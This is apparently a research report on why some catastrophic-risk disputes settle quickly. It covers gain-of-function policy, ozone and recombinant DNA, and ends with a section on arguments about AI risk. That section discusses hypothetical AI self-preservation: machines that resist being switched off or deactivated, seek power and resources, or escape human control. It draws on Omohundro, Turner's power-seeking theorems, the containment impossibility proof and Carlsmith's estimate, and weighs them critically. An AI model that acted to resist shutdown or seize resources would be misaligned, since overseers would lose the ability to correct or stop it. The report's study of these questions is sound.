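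By 2024 the department had reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded one without its riskiest part, and rejected one. But in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or much of the research was escaping review, and Epstein found neither explanation reassuring. Few outsiders could check, and in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch called on the government to publish the content of its reviews in advance.

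### COVID-19

COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Most pandemics whose animal source is known began when a virus passed directly from animals to people, and many virologists believe this one began that way at a market. Wuhan also has an institute that studied and engineered related bat coronaviruses, some of them with NIH money. In 2025, Epstein found no definitive evidence for either an animal or a laboratory origin. NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too different genetically to have produced the pandemic virus, but that does not establish what other viruses the institute may have held.

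Official assessments disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In 2023 the US intelligence community reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency also leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. An expert group at the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the necessary data. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed the opinions of 168 experts for a 2024 report, which added no new evidence about what happened. On average, the experts put the chance of a natural origin at 77 per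 cent and of a research accident at 21 per cent.

A firm answer about the pandemic's origin would settle less than both sides tend to suppose. Laboratories would be no safer if the virus were proved to have a natural origin. Proof of a laboratory accident would show that research can start a pandemic, but estimating a yearly rate from one accident would require knowing how many laboratories were doing comparable work, and under what conditions. Such proof would not refute Fouchier's estimate either, because he calculated the risk only for a laboratory with his own precautions.

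The pandemic did provide evidence about severity. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, close to the 17 million at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. In most countries the virus killed well under 1 per cent of the people it infected, so a new virus can cause a catastrophe even if Fouchier is right that a death rate of 60 per cent is unrealistic.

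### Words and values

In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the institute that had funded the Wuhan project, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether the project was gain-of-function research. Epstein attributes the quarrel to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that increased a virus's ability to cause disease, which the Wuhan research did. Fauci meant work that needed review under the 2017 rules, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan research did not. They could therefore have agreed on every fact about the experiments and still disagreed about what to call them. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, a 2021 article, argued that better safety rules would require a more precise definition of which experiments are worrying.

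A precise definition would not remove the disagreement about values. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, relied on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War. They argued that an experiment that endangers lives is justified only if its benefits offset the danger and no safer method could achieve them. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that the code was written for research on human subjects, so Lipsitch and his co-authors had to extend it to bystanders. The extension seems reasonable because bystanders have not consented to the risk, but it leaves open who decides whether the benefits are large enough.

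Even agreement on Fouchier's probabilities would not settle the question for everyone. Kent started from a British rule that allows a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Fouchier's probabilities combined with his opponents' death tolls give an expected number of deaths between 10 and 7,000 times higher. Someone who applied the rule without allowing for benefits would reject the experiments on either estimate, while someone who weighed Fouchier's small risk against natural pandemics would probably approve them.

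### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined the rules for potential pandemic pathogens with those for other research open to misuse. Epstein criticised it for dropping the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the order also told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for such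 work.

The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a replacement. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date of 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

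- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to agriculture.

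The policy also bans federally funded life sciences research in countries of concern, or with institutions or individuals of concern abroad. Research in a middle category, "potential" dangerous research, can still go ahead after review. The scientist and a committee at the institution first assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work outside the prohibited category. A single government-wide review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

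The policy does not ban privately funded experiments, and according to its text, stopping them would require a new law. It also does not prohibit purely computational work, unless that work involves an entity of concern.

Official bodies welcomed the policy, but scientists' organisations were more guarded. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) summarised it for a federation of American biological societies without endorsing or opposing it. Researchers had objected to earlier rules because nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein answered that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast. Both points apply to the new policy, which covers many more experiments than the 2017 rules did.

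NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that work already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had its own procedures. Counting from the policy's date, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether they had met these deadlines. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees.

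### Whether a ban answers the question

The US government has decided not to fund these experiments, but did not base the decision on a new estimate of the risk. The policy states that in some cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, but gives no probability of an accident or a pandemic. Experts are to judge whether a dangerous outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. People can therefore still call the ban a mistake or overdue, depending on whether they accept Fouchier's figures or those of Lipsitch and Inglesby.

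The question is therefore open by the definition used here. The two estimates would lead a government that weighs risks against benefits to opposite decisions, and the policy must come up for review at least every four years. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from December 2023, says the H5N1 controversy "was never resolved". The ban may make the facts harder to establish if the work moves to private laboratories or to countries that report fewer accidents. By contrast, years of supervised experiments supplied the missing evidence after the moratorium on recombinant DNA.

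The new review body will face the same problem each time it weighs the risks and benefits of research in the middle category. The most useful information would be how often people make mistakes in laboratories like the applicant's. In 2017, Ritterson and Casagrande asked for a national system to collect those data, but the 2026 policy does not create one.

### Dates for gain-of-function research

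| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Raised | Late 2011, when the NSABB reviewed the H5N1 ferret studies |
| First quantified | 2012, by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*; the two opposed estimates compared here followed in December 2014 and January 2015 |
| Settled | Still open in December 2026. The US ban on federal funding settled a decision, without an agreed estimate of the risk |
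| Time to settlement | None; 15 years have passed since 2011 |
| Reopened | Not applicable, because the question never closed; laboratory accidents revived the dispute in 2014, and COVID-19 did so from 2020 |

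## What the fast cases had that the slow ones lacked

Physicists ruled out atmospheric ignition and each of the collider dangers within eight years. The question of nuclear winter has been open for 44 years, and that of the risk of gain-of-function research for 15. The table compares the four cases on seven features of the question and four features of the people who studied it. The scores are rough judgements, and hindsight may have biased them.

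| | Atmospheric ignition | Collider dangers | Nuclear winter | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 1942 | 1983; in public, 1999 | 1982 | 2011 |
| First number | 1942 | 1983 | 1982 | 2012 |
| Settled | 1945 or 1946 | Between 1983 and 2009, one danger at a time | Open | Open |
| Expert spread | Too small to affect the decision | Too small to affect the decision | Factor of 14 to 135 in the soot from a regional war | Factor of 40 million in the yearly chance of a pandemic |
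| **The question** | | | | |
| Bounding argument from well-tested laws | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Natural experiment | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Short causal chain | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| No human behaviour in the chain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hazard stays the same during study | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Asks whether, not how often or how much | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wide margin | Partly | Yes | No | No |
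| **The people** | | | | |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Small expert group | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Secrecy | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Analysts have a stake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each Yes counts as 1 and each Partly as a half, ignition scores 5 out of 7 on the features of the question, colliders score 6, and the two open cases score half a point each. Nobody has shown that the features deserve equal weight, but the gap is wide enough that most other weights would give the same ranking.

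### Features of the question

A bounding argument saves time because experts can accept it without agreeing on the details. Two physicists who disagree about how readily nitrogen fuses can both accept a calculation that assumes every collision causes a reaction. Almost any hazard has an upper limit, but the limit is useful only if it falls below the danger level. A nuclear war, for example, cannot make more soot than there is carbon in the things that burn, but that limit is far above the amount that would ruin harvests. A useful bounding argument and a wide margin are therefore hardly separate features.

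A wide margin also settles a question partly by definition, since a question counts as settled once the remaining spread in estimates cannot change the decision. The strongest and weakest lunar bounds on strangelets differ by a factor of 500,000, but that question could still be settled because theory put the risk many orders of magnitude below both.

Natural experiments replace a disputed model with an observation, though experts may then dispute how closely the natural event resembles the planned one, as they did with the Moon and with forest fires. A question can also be settled quickly without a natural experiment, as the ignition question was.

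A long causal chain makes it hard to estimate how bad things will be, but it can make it easier to show that nothing will happen, because one broken link is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If each step is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction and the errors are independent, a chain of four steps is uncertain by a factor of 9 and a chain of nine steps by a factor of 27. A strangelet catastrophe required four unlikely conditions to hold together. If each had one chance in a hundred, independently, all four would hold one time in 100 million. A long chain probably delays an answer only where nobody can show that one of the links is impossible or nearly so.

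No law of nature limits what people will do. Generals choose targets, governments ban food exports and tired technicians ignore alarms. People also react to forecasts, so a government that believes in nuclear winter may store food and make the famine smaller. Yet insurers predict the number of car crashes in a country fairly well, because they have records of millions of crashes. Human behaviour seems to make risks hard to predict mainly where records are thin. There are few records of laboratory accidents because hardly anyone has collected them, and few of nuclear war because it has rarely happened.

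Later work can build on earlier work when the hazard stays the same. Nitrogen nuclei behaved the same way in 1979 as in 1942. Arsenals, however, have shrunk since the 1980s and builders have changed the materials in cities, so researchers must spend part of their effort accounting for those changes. A stable hazard explains only part of the difference, because bombs and colliders also became more powerful. Physicists could check whether the old argument covered the new energies and extend it if it did not.

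One good argument can show that something cannot happen, but finding out how often something happens usually takes records, and rarer events require more of them. Neither side of the gain-of-function dispute denies that a worker could catch a virus and pass it on, so the question of possibility was settled at once, but the decision was still as hard as before. Frequency questions are not always slow to settle, however. Astronomers agree fairly well on how often large asteroids strike the Earth, because craters and telescope surveys provide a long record.

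### Deadlines, small groups and stakes

A deadline can speed up an answer only when people already have the data and know how to do the calculation. The Trinity test had a date, and the Brookhaven reviewers finished in about two months. Gryphon also had a deadline when it studied gain-of-function research, as did the White House when it promised a new policy within 120 days, but neither produced an agreed estimate of the risk.

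Small groups reach agreement more easily, but some of that agreement may only reflect how few people were looking for objections. Suppose each competent expert has a 5 per cent chance of finding and defending a serious objection, independently of the others. In a group of 10, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody objects. In a group of 100, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The same question, on the same evidence, would look settled in the small group and open in the large one. This is a reason to trust the 1945 date for ignition less than the collider dates, since any physicist could attack the collider reviews and a few did.

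Secrecy keeps the group small, but it can also prolong a dispute. When Dudley raised the alarm about ignition in 1975, his readers could not look up the calculation that had settled the question. The collider reviewers published their work and finished about as quickly, so secrecy does not explain the speed of the fast cases.

Analysts had a stake in all four cases, so a stake alone cannot explain the difference, but how the stakes were distributed might. Most of the physicists who cleared the bomb and the colliders wanted to use them, and few well-placed people stood to gain by disagreeing. In the two open cases, rival groups had budgets, careers or public positions to defend, so every estimate met a motivated critic. Weak opposition may therefore explain some of the speed in the fast cases. Later measurements and calculations supported the original verdict on ignition, although the scientists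 who made them also worked in weapons laboratories or on weapons-related programmes.

### Recombinant DNA: safe experience

In 1972 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory, according to AI Impacts. In 1973 biologists began to raise the wider danger formally. The scientists leading the research started the debate, and the public joined in within a year, according to Hardy's *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*. These scientists had strong professional reasons to keep quiet, so experts with a stake in research do not always play down its risks.

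Anyone judging by the seven features would have expected a long dispute. No scientific law limited how harmful a recombinant microbe could be, the chain of events leading to harm included laboratory mistakes, and the techniques changed from year to year. It helped somewhat that bacteria and viruses exchange genes naturally and that the chain was fairly short, so the case would score about 1 out of 7.

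The dispute over recombinant DNA faded within about a decade. The Asilomar rules forbade experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes. NIH made the rules a condition of funding and began to relax them in 1978. Nobody had calculated the risk. Berg said in 2015 that members of his committee had really believed there was "little or no risk", but that "nobody could say zero risk".

A safe record is weaker evidence than it looks. By the reasoning used for the lorry and the bridge, 10,000 laboratory-years without an outbreak show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. With 1,000 laboratories, a rate just under that limit would still mean an outbreak about every three years. Biologists could be more confident because they also learned why the microbes were harmless. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. In the late 1970s,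 NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that they were far less likely to cause infection than the virus itself.

Researchers can gain such experience only if early failures would be tolerable. Biologists could begin with weakened bacteria and harmless genes. But virologists who make a flu virus spread between mammals are testing the dangerous property from the start, and their first serious failure could cause a pandemic.

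### Ozone: estimates that fell while the danger grew

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

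Accounts differ even on what the two men first predicted. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives an ozone loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a century, while the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20 to 30 per cent. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences then revised the estimate four times in eight years.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
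|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The 1979 panel expected half of its predicted 16.5 per cent ozone depletion to occur within 30 years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) describes a British government study that cast doubt on whether such estimates meant much, because the process was so poorly understood. The estimates later fell, partly because emissions dropped as consumers and companies began to abandon CFC sprays, and partly because the chemistry was revised. By 1984 the official estimate was about a fifth of its peak, and many governments took this as a reason to wait.

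In October 1984 a British group led by Joe Farman found that 40 per cent of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared during the southern spring. The loss was so unexpected that the group at first suspected a faulty instrument. The group published its finding in May 1985, fifteen months after the lowest American estimate, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

The panels had estimated a global average, so a seasonal loss over one continent did not directly contradict their figures. But the models had predicted nothing like it, because they generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, which convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues report that ozone had already fallen by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent worldwide by 1980. The ozone layer was thinning while the forecasts were improving. In *Learning about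 ozone depletion* (2008), Paul Crutzen, who had also helped to raise the alarm about nuclear winter, and Michael Oppenheimer warn from this case that science can mislead policymakers when it relies on a simplified model of a complex system and few observations.

The features fit the ozone case better than they fit recombinant DNA. Ozone scores about half a point, for a moderately short chain, so a forecaster would have expected a long dispute, and it lasted more than a decade. But the forecaster could not have told from the features that direct observation of the harm would end it. Measurements in 1986 and 1987 traced the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Historians disagree about how much the hole influenced that treaty. Some decisions had come much earlier. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* notes that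 the academy supported Rowland and Molina's theory in 1976 but advised postponing regulation, and that the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978 anyway.

In both cases the decisive evidence built up while the activity continued. This suggests an eighth feature: whether people can observe a danger at a scale they can survive. Ozone loss became visible over one continent before it was severe everywhere, whereas nobody can start a small nuclear war to measure the smoke. Even if the list explains all six cases once this feature is added, that wouldn't confirm the feature, because it was chosen to fit two of them. It still has to be tested on other cases.

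### What it means for a dispute to end

The philosophers Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited *Scientific Controversies*, a collection of studies of how disputes end. In their *Preface* (1987), they argue that a dispute over, say, the safety of nuclear power is never purely scientific, because ethical and political interests help shape it. A chapter in the book, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, distinguishes five senses of closure. A dispute may close by sound argument, when people accept one side's reasoning because it is correct. It may also close by consensus, whether or not the agreed view is right; by a procedure such as a ruling; by negotiation; or by "natural death", when people lose interest.

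The collider questions come closest to closure by sound argument. Critics published objections to particular assumptions, and the reviewers corrected their work or replied. The court rulings on the colliders were closure by procedure. The nuclear winter debate nearly died a natural death after 1991 but then revived, which would have been less likely if argument had closed it. The 2026 American policy on gain-of-function research settled one decision by procedure. For recombinant DNA, the procedure came before the evidence.

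Ignition is harder to classify, because it was settled quickly only if private agreement counts. A handful of cleared physicists had reached a consensus by 1945, and a detailed argument that survives on paper came a year later. Under the standard of the collider cases, which requires an argument open to outside critics, the question was not settled until 1979, and settling it took 37 years instead of three or four. Gain-of-function research has been in dispute for less than half as long. Most of the 37 years were due to secrecy rather than the difficulty of the physics, since no competent expert is known to have argued after the war that the risk was serious.

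A dispute can also end for some people and continue for others. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005), a study of the long argument over the sweetener saccharin, divides the participants into researchers, official assessors, politicians and the public. He argues that when all of them take part, no single closure ends the dispute for everyone. This report's definition of a settled question counts only the experts, so it leaves out the public alarm about colliders that continued into 2008.

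Even when argument appears to have closed a dispute, observers can disagree about whether it did. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards use the dispute over vitamin C and cancer to illustrate rival ways of studying controversy. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that huge doses of the vitamin helped cancer patients, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. On one account, the trials refuted him. On another, the medical establishment closed the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials. Both could accurately describe the same events, because whether it was reasonable to refuse another trial depends on whether the earlier ones were sound. An observer has to check whether anyone answered the critic's specific objections. At Brookhaven, the reviewers answered Kent's objections and recalculated their bounds.

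### Cases chosen with hindsight

Anyone who already knows which questions were settled quickly can find something they share. Suppose a feature has no effect on speed, and each of the four cases has a 50 per cent chance of showing it. Two of the 16 equally likely patterns separate the fast pair perfectly from the slow pair, so the feature has a 1 in 8 chance of looking like a perfect explanation.

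The table lists eleven features, and three of them get a clear Yes in both fast cases and a clear No in both slow ones: a bounding argument, no human behaviour involved, and a question about whether the event can happen. If all eleven were unrelated to speed and independent of each other, three or more perfect splits would still occur about 15 per cent of the time, so the pattern is poor evidence by itself. The better reason to take these three features seriously is that one can explain how each would save time and check the explanation against what the experts argued about.

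The selection may be biased in another way. If a scientist raises a fear and a colleague refutes it within hours, no dispute follows and historians have nothing to study. Many fast cases have probably gone unrecorded for this reason, including some in messy fields such as biology, where the features would have predicted delay.

A short list of cases that AI Impacts compiled for a different purpose includes one more that fits. Since about 2005, scientists who search for extraterrestrial life have argued over whether to send messages to it, which might attract a hostile civilisation. Conferences in 2010 and 2015 ended without agreement. The risk depends on how beings nobody has observed would behave, and there is no record to consult. Supporters argued that aliens could probably detect Earth's radio signals anyway, so a message would add little danger. This was something like a bounding argument,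 but it did not persuade the critics. Another slow case with the expected features mildly supports the pattern, but the dispute has involved few people and little research, which could also explain why it has not ended.

The features also tend to occur together, and four cases are too few to separate their effects. Where no people are involved, physics may cover the whole chain of events. That makes a bounding argument possible, which makes it sensible to ask whether the event can happen at all. Three features in the table perfectly separate the fast cases from the slow ones, and any one of them would explain the outcomes as well as all three together. They may even share a single cause. AI Impacts points out that biologists in the 1970s lacked the kind of theory that had let the bomb physicists evaluate their risk with confidence.

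The ozone case helps a little with this problem. Changes in human emissions moved some of the estimates, but the worst error came from chemistry that the experts' theory left out, in a part of the chain that involved no people. Removing human behaviour from the question would therefore not have been enough to settle it.

### Why reassurance comes faster

Both fast cases ended in reassurance, which is to be expected because a sound bounding argument for safety can exist only if the activity is safe. If a bomb could have ignited the air, every calculation that ruled this out would have been wrong somewhere, and people who kept checking might have found the mistake.

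A danger can in principle be proved quickly, by resolving every doubtful assumption in favor of safety and showing that catastrophe still follows. Astronomers could do this within weeks for an asteroid heading straight for the Earth. Few other dangers are so simple, because the proof has to establish every step that leads to catastrophe. In 1990 the TTAPS scientists came close to such an argument about nuclear winter, because even their lowest value for smoke implied a large loss of sunlight, but later critics could reject the conclusion by disputing that value. A danger that strikes only occasionally is even harder to prove, since no argument can show that a laboratory will start a pandemic in any particular year.

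So if a question takes a long time to settle, that may itself be weak evidence of danger. Suppose people start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that some activity is seriously dangerous, and experts study it for ten years. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Result after ten years | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Revised chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that it is safe | 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
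| Experts agree that it is dangerous | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| The question is still open | 50% | 90% | 17% |

Bayes' rule gives the last figure as

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 17%.

After ten years without an answer, the estimated chance of danger has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. A reassuring answer would have lowered it to one in 226, although that figure depends heavily on the assumption that experts rarely clear a dangerous activity by mistake.

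The effect almost disappears for questions that would be hard to settle in any case. If a safe activity involves people, poor records and a long chain, experts may have only a 15 per cent chance of finding a convincing argument for its safety within ten years. The question would then stay open 85 per cent of the time even if there were no danger, and the revised figure would be

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 10.5%.

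A long dispute is therefore evidence about the risk only if a safe activity would probably have been proved safe quickly. That isn't true of nuclear winter or gain-of-function research, so the length of those disputes is very weak evidence about which side is right. Recombinant DNA research also went years without a proof of safety, and most of the experiments turned out to be harmless.

Each further decade without an answer should change the estimate less than the first did, because the same obstacle may have blocked progress throughout. Repeating the first calculation would raise 17 per cent to 26 per cent after another ten years, but only by treating the second decade as independent evidence. Years in which few people looked for an answer should count for even less, and for nuclear winter those include most of the years between 1991 and 2006.

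## Attempts to settle AI risk by argument

The question about AI is whether advanced systems could kill or disempower most of humanity, either by escaping human control or through people's use of them. This question is nearly as old as the fear about the atmosphere. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, whom AI Impacts quotes, wrote that if intelligent machines were possible, people should expect them "to take control" at some stage.

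Since 2008 several authors have tried to answer the question of AI risk, or part of it, by reasoning alone. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could settle the question of atmospheric ignition this way because LA-602 relied on measured laws and its conclusion held under worst-case assumptions. An argument about AI would need both properties to be as conclusive. Whether it concludes that AI is safe or dangerous, it has to hold when every doubt is resolved in favour of the opposite conclusion.

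### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In a 2008 conference paper, "The Basic AI Drives", the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people switching it off, because it cannot win games while it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, *instrumental convergence*: intelligent agents with very different goals will probably share some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal.

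Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun answer that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that machines would have no such drive unless someone built it in. But the chess machine would protect itself only so that it could keep playing chess, which doesn't require a drive to dominate.

A better reply is that a reason to do something may not be sufficient. A delivery driver would find a second van useful on almost any round but rarely steals one, because theft takes time and risks arrest. Whether an AI system would seize resources depends on how much it would gain and on the effort and risk involved, and Omohundro and Bostrom had no measurements of these. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task within today's budget would gain little from seizing resources.

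### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) states part of this idea mathematically. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. The paper measures the agent's power in a state by the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

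Suppose a robot can go left into a room where it shuts down for good, or right into a corridor that leads to a library and a workshop, and it can stay in either. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and the library or the workshop has it in the other four, so going right is best for two-thirds of the reward functions.

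The general proof uses the same symmetry. If going left is best under some order, swapping the rewards of the shutdown room and the library makes going right best. Each order that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right. The orders that put the workshop first are unpaired, and they also favour right.

If each room's reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's expected reward is 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3. With *n* rooms on the right, both the expected reward there and the chance that going right is best are *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With 99 rooms, both are 0.99. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, in which being caught leads to a single final screen and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, including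 many unrelated to the game's score. They conclude that agents that maximise their average reward would likewise generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

"Most reward functions" refers to the number of possible reward functions, not to how likely training is to produce them. Most five-letter strings are not English words, but most of the ones people type are, because people do not type at random. Developers do not choose rewards at random either, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If training reliably produced one of the two orders that put shutdown first, the robot would go left every time, and the theorem would still be true.

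The theorem also assumes that the agent acts perfectly. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the results to nearly perfect agents. In the robot example, the right-hand side still offers more power as long as the robot's mistakes lose it less than 1/6 on average, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. The extension doesn't establish what goals training produces. In an essay that year, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that a system trained with rewards need not try to maximise them.

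Two philosophers have examined how well such results support a prediction of catastrophe. In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow also imagined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality favours choices that keep options open, preserve the agent's desires and leave less to chance, but does not create a general bias towards acquiring resources. He thought this gave at best weak support to the prediction. In "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show", David Thorstad argued that the leading theorems fail to establish that artificial agents would seek power in a way that disempowers humanity. A robot could prefer a corridor with two doors without being disposed to overthrow a government, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking harms other agents.

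The theorems are mathematically sound, and they rebut the objection that people expect machines to protect themselves only because they imagine them as human. But they fail the test as evidence of danger. The argument also needs a premise about trained systems that nobody has derived from a law, and the conclusion no longer follows if we make a favourable assumption about those systems instead.

### A proof that no checker is perfect

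Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) whether people could at least check a program before running it. They relied on Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

Their proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which always correctly reports whether a given program would harm people.
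2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether *T* stops.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

This holds under any assumptions about the goals of AI systems, but it does not show that any particular system is dangerous. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but anyone can verify that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print the word "banana", but this is no reason to expect that a given program will print it.

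Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of the busy beaver, the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. They noted that for programs with five internal states, mathematicians had found a record-holder that ran for 47,176,870 steps, but did not know whether about 40 other programs would ever stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but in 2024 an online group proved that the record-holder was the five-state busy beaver by working through the remaining programs with methods suited to each.

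A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It could approve only programs that it can prove harmless, so it would reject many harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one. Bounding arguments work this way, and the theorem does not rule out such a checker. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of software like this, such as programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these restrictions would make a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) useless for the work people want from it, such as fighting epidemics. They may be right, but that is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not prove.

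### Carlsmith's chain of six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2070 instead of proving a theorem. He divided the path to catastrophe into six causal steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
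| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

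He rounded the result to 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The chain resembles the one for strangelets, but physicists had collision data showing that one link in the strangelet chain was almost impossible. Carlsmith gives his least likely links a probability of 40 per cent, and all six figures are his own judgements. When he entered low and high values he considered defensible, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

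The two steps at 40 per cent concern how hard it is to give a system the right goals and whether people could recover after serious failures. Raising both to certainty would lift the result from 5 to 32 per cent, while raising the other four to certainty would lift it only to 16 per cent.

Reviewers invited by Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, disagreed far more widely. Their overall estimates ranged from about 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million, from Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A product of six probabilities can exceed 77 per cent only if each of them does, so Soares's estimate requires far higher probabilities for the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40 per cent. Disagreement about the first two steps alone could not have produced it, since making them certain would less than double Carlsmith's result.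 Thorstad's estimate requires at least one step below 8 per cent, and Carlsmith put none below 40.

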